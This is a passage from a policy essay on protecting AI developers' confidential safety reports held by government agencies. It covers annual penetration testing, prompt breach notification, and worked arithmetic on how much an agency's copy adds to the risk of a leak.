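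An agency should also pay outsiders to try to break into the reporting system before it holds real reports, and repeat the test every year. The testers can work with invented reports, so they don't need to see any developer's figures. They should try routes that have worked elsewhere, including a supplier's key, a remote-access device and the login page. Testing costs money and takes the system out of use temporarily. A clean result is limited evidence of security, because a team with three weeks and a small budget cannot replicate what an intelligence service could do in a year.

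Developers need to hear about a breach quickly. CISA discovered its intruder on 26 January 2024 but didn't send its letter to the plants until 20 June, almost five months later. EMA, by contrast, was informing the affected companies while it was still investigating. An AI developer that learns within days that someone may have read its headcounts can warn the team they show to be growing and watch more closely for approaches to its members. A warning five months later might arrive after a spy had recruited one of them.

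The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The agency could face the same limit for warning developers that someone may have gained unauthorized access to their reports, even if nobody has proved a theft. Investigators may object that an early warning tips off an intruder they are still watching, so the law could allow a short delay if a senior official approves it in writing. Frequent warnings about minor scares could also make developers more reluctant to volunteer information, but they would trust the agency less if they learned of a breach from a newspaper.

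### Comparing the agency with the developer

An agency may guard its files better than the developer guards the originals, but its copy still adds to the risk. A thief needs to get into only one of the two:

added chance of losing the report = (1 − developer's chance of losing it) × agency's chance of losing it

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the report leaks from the invented developer's systems and a 5% chance that it leaks from the agency's. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 24%, so giving the agency a copy adds four percentage points even though the agency is more secure. If the developer's chance of a leak were 90%, the copy would add only half a point. A developer with poor security therefore has a weak case for refusing to share a report, and one that has improved its security has more reason to ask how the agency stores it.

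The two risks may not be independent. If the developer and the agency both use the same remote-access product, a single flaw could expose both, and the agency's copy would add less to a total risk that was already high. Sending similar reports to several bodies would add more. Three state agencies, each with a 5% chance of a leak, would add about 11 percentage points to the developer's 20%. The states could reduce the added risk by sharing one well-guarded store, although it would be a more attractive target than any of their separate ones.

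The contents of the copy matter more than these differences in security. If the agency has a 5% chance of a leak, giving it the technique paragraph would add about $24 million in expected losses, the same as for an auditor's copy. If the copy instead contained only agent spending and headcounts, and these raised a spy's chance of stealing the $500 million secret by one percentage point, the same leak rate would add $250,000. Halving the chance of a leak would halve either loss, while leaving out the paragraph cuts the expected loss by about 99%. The developer can therefore send the spending and headcounts to an agency with ordinary security, provided that the agency deletes them on a fixed date and promises a prompt warning. The developer should not send the technique paragraph even to an agency with excellent security.
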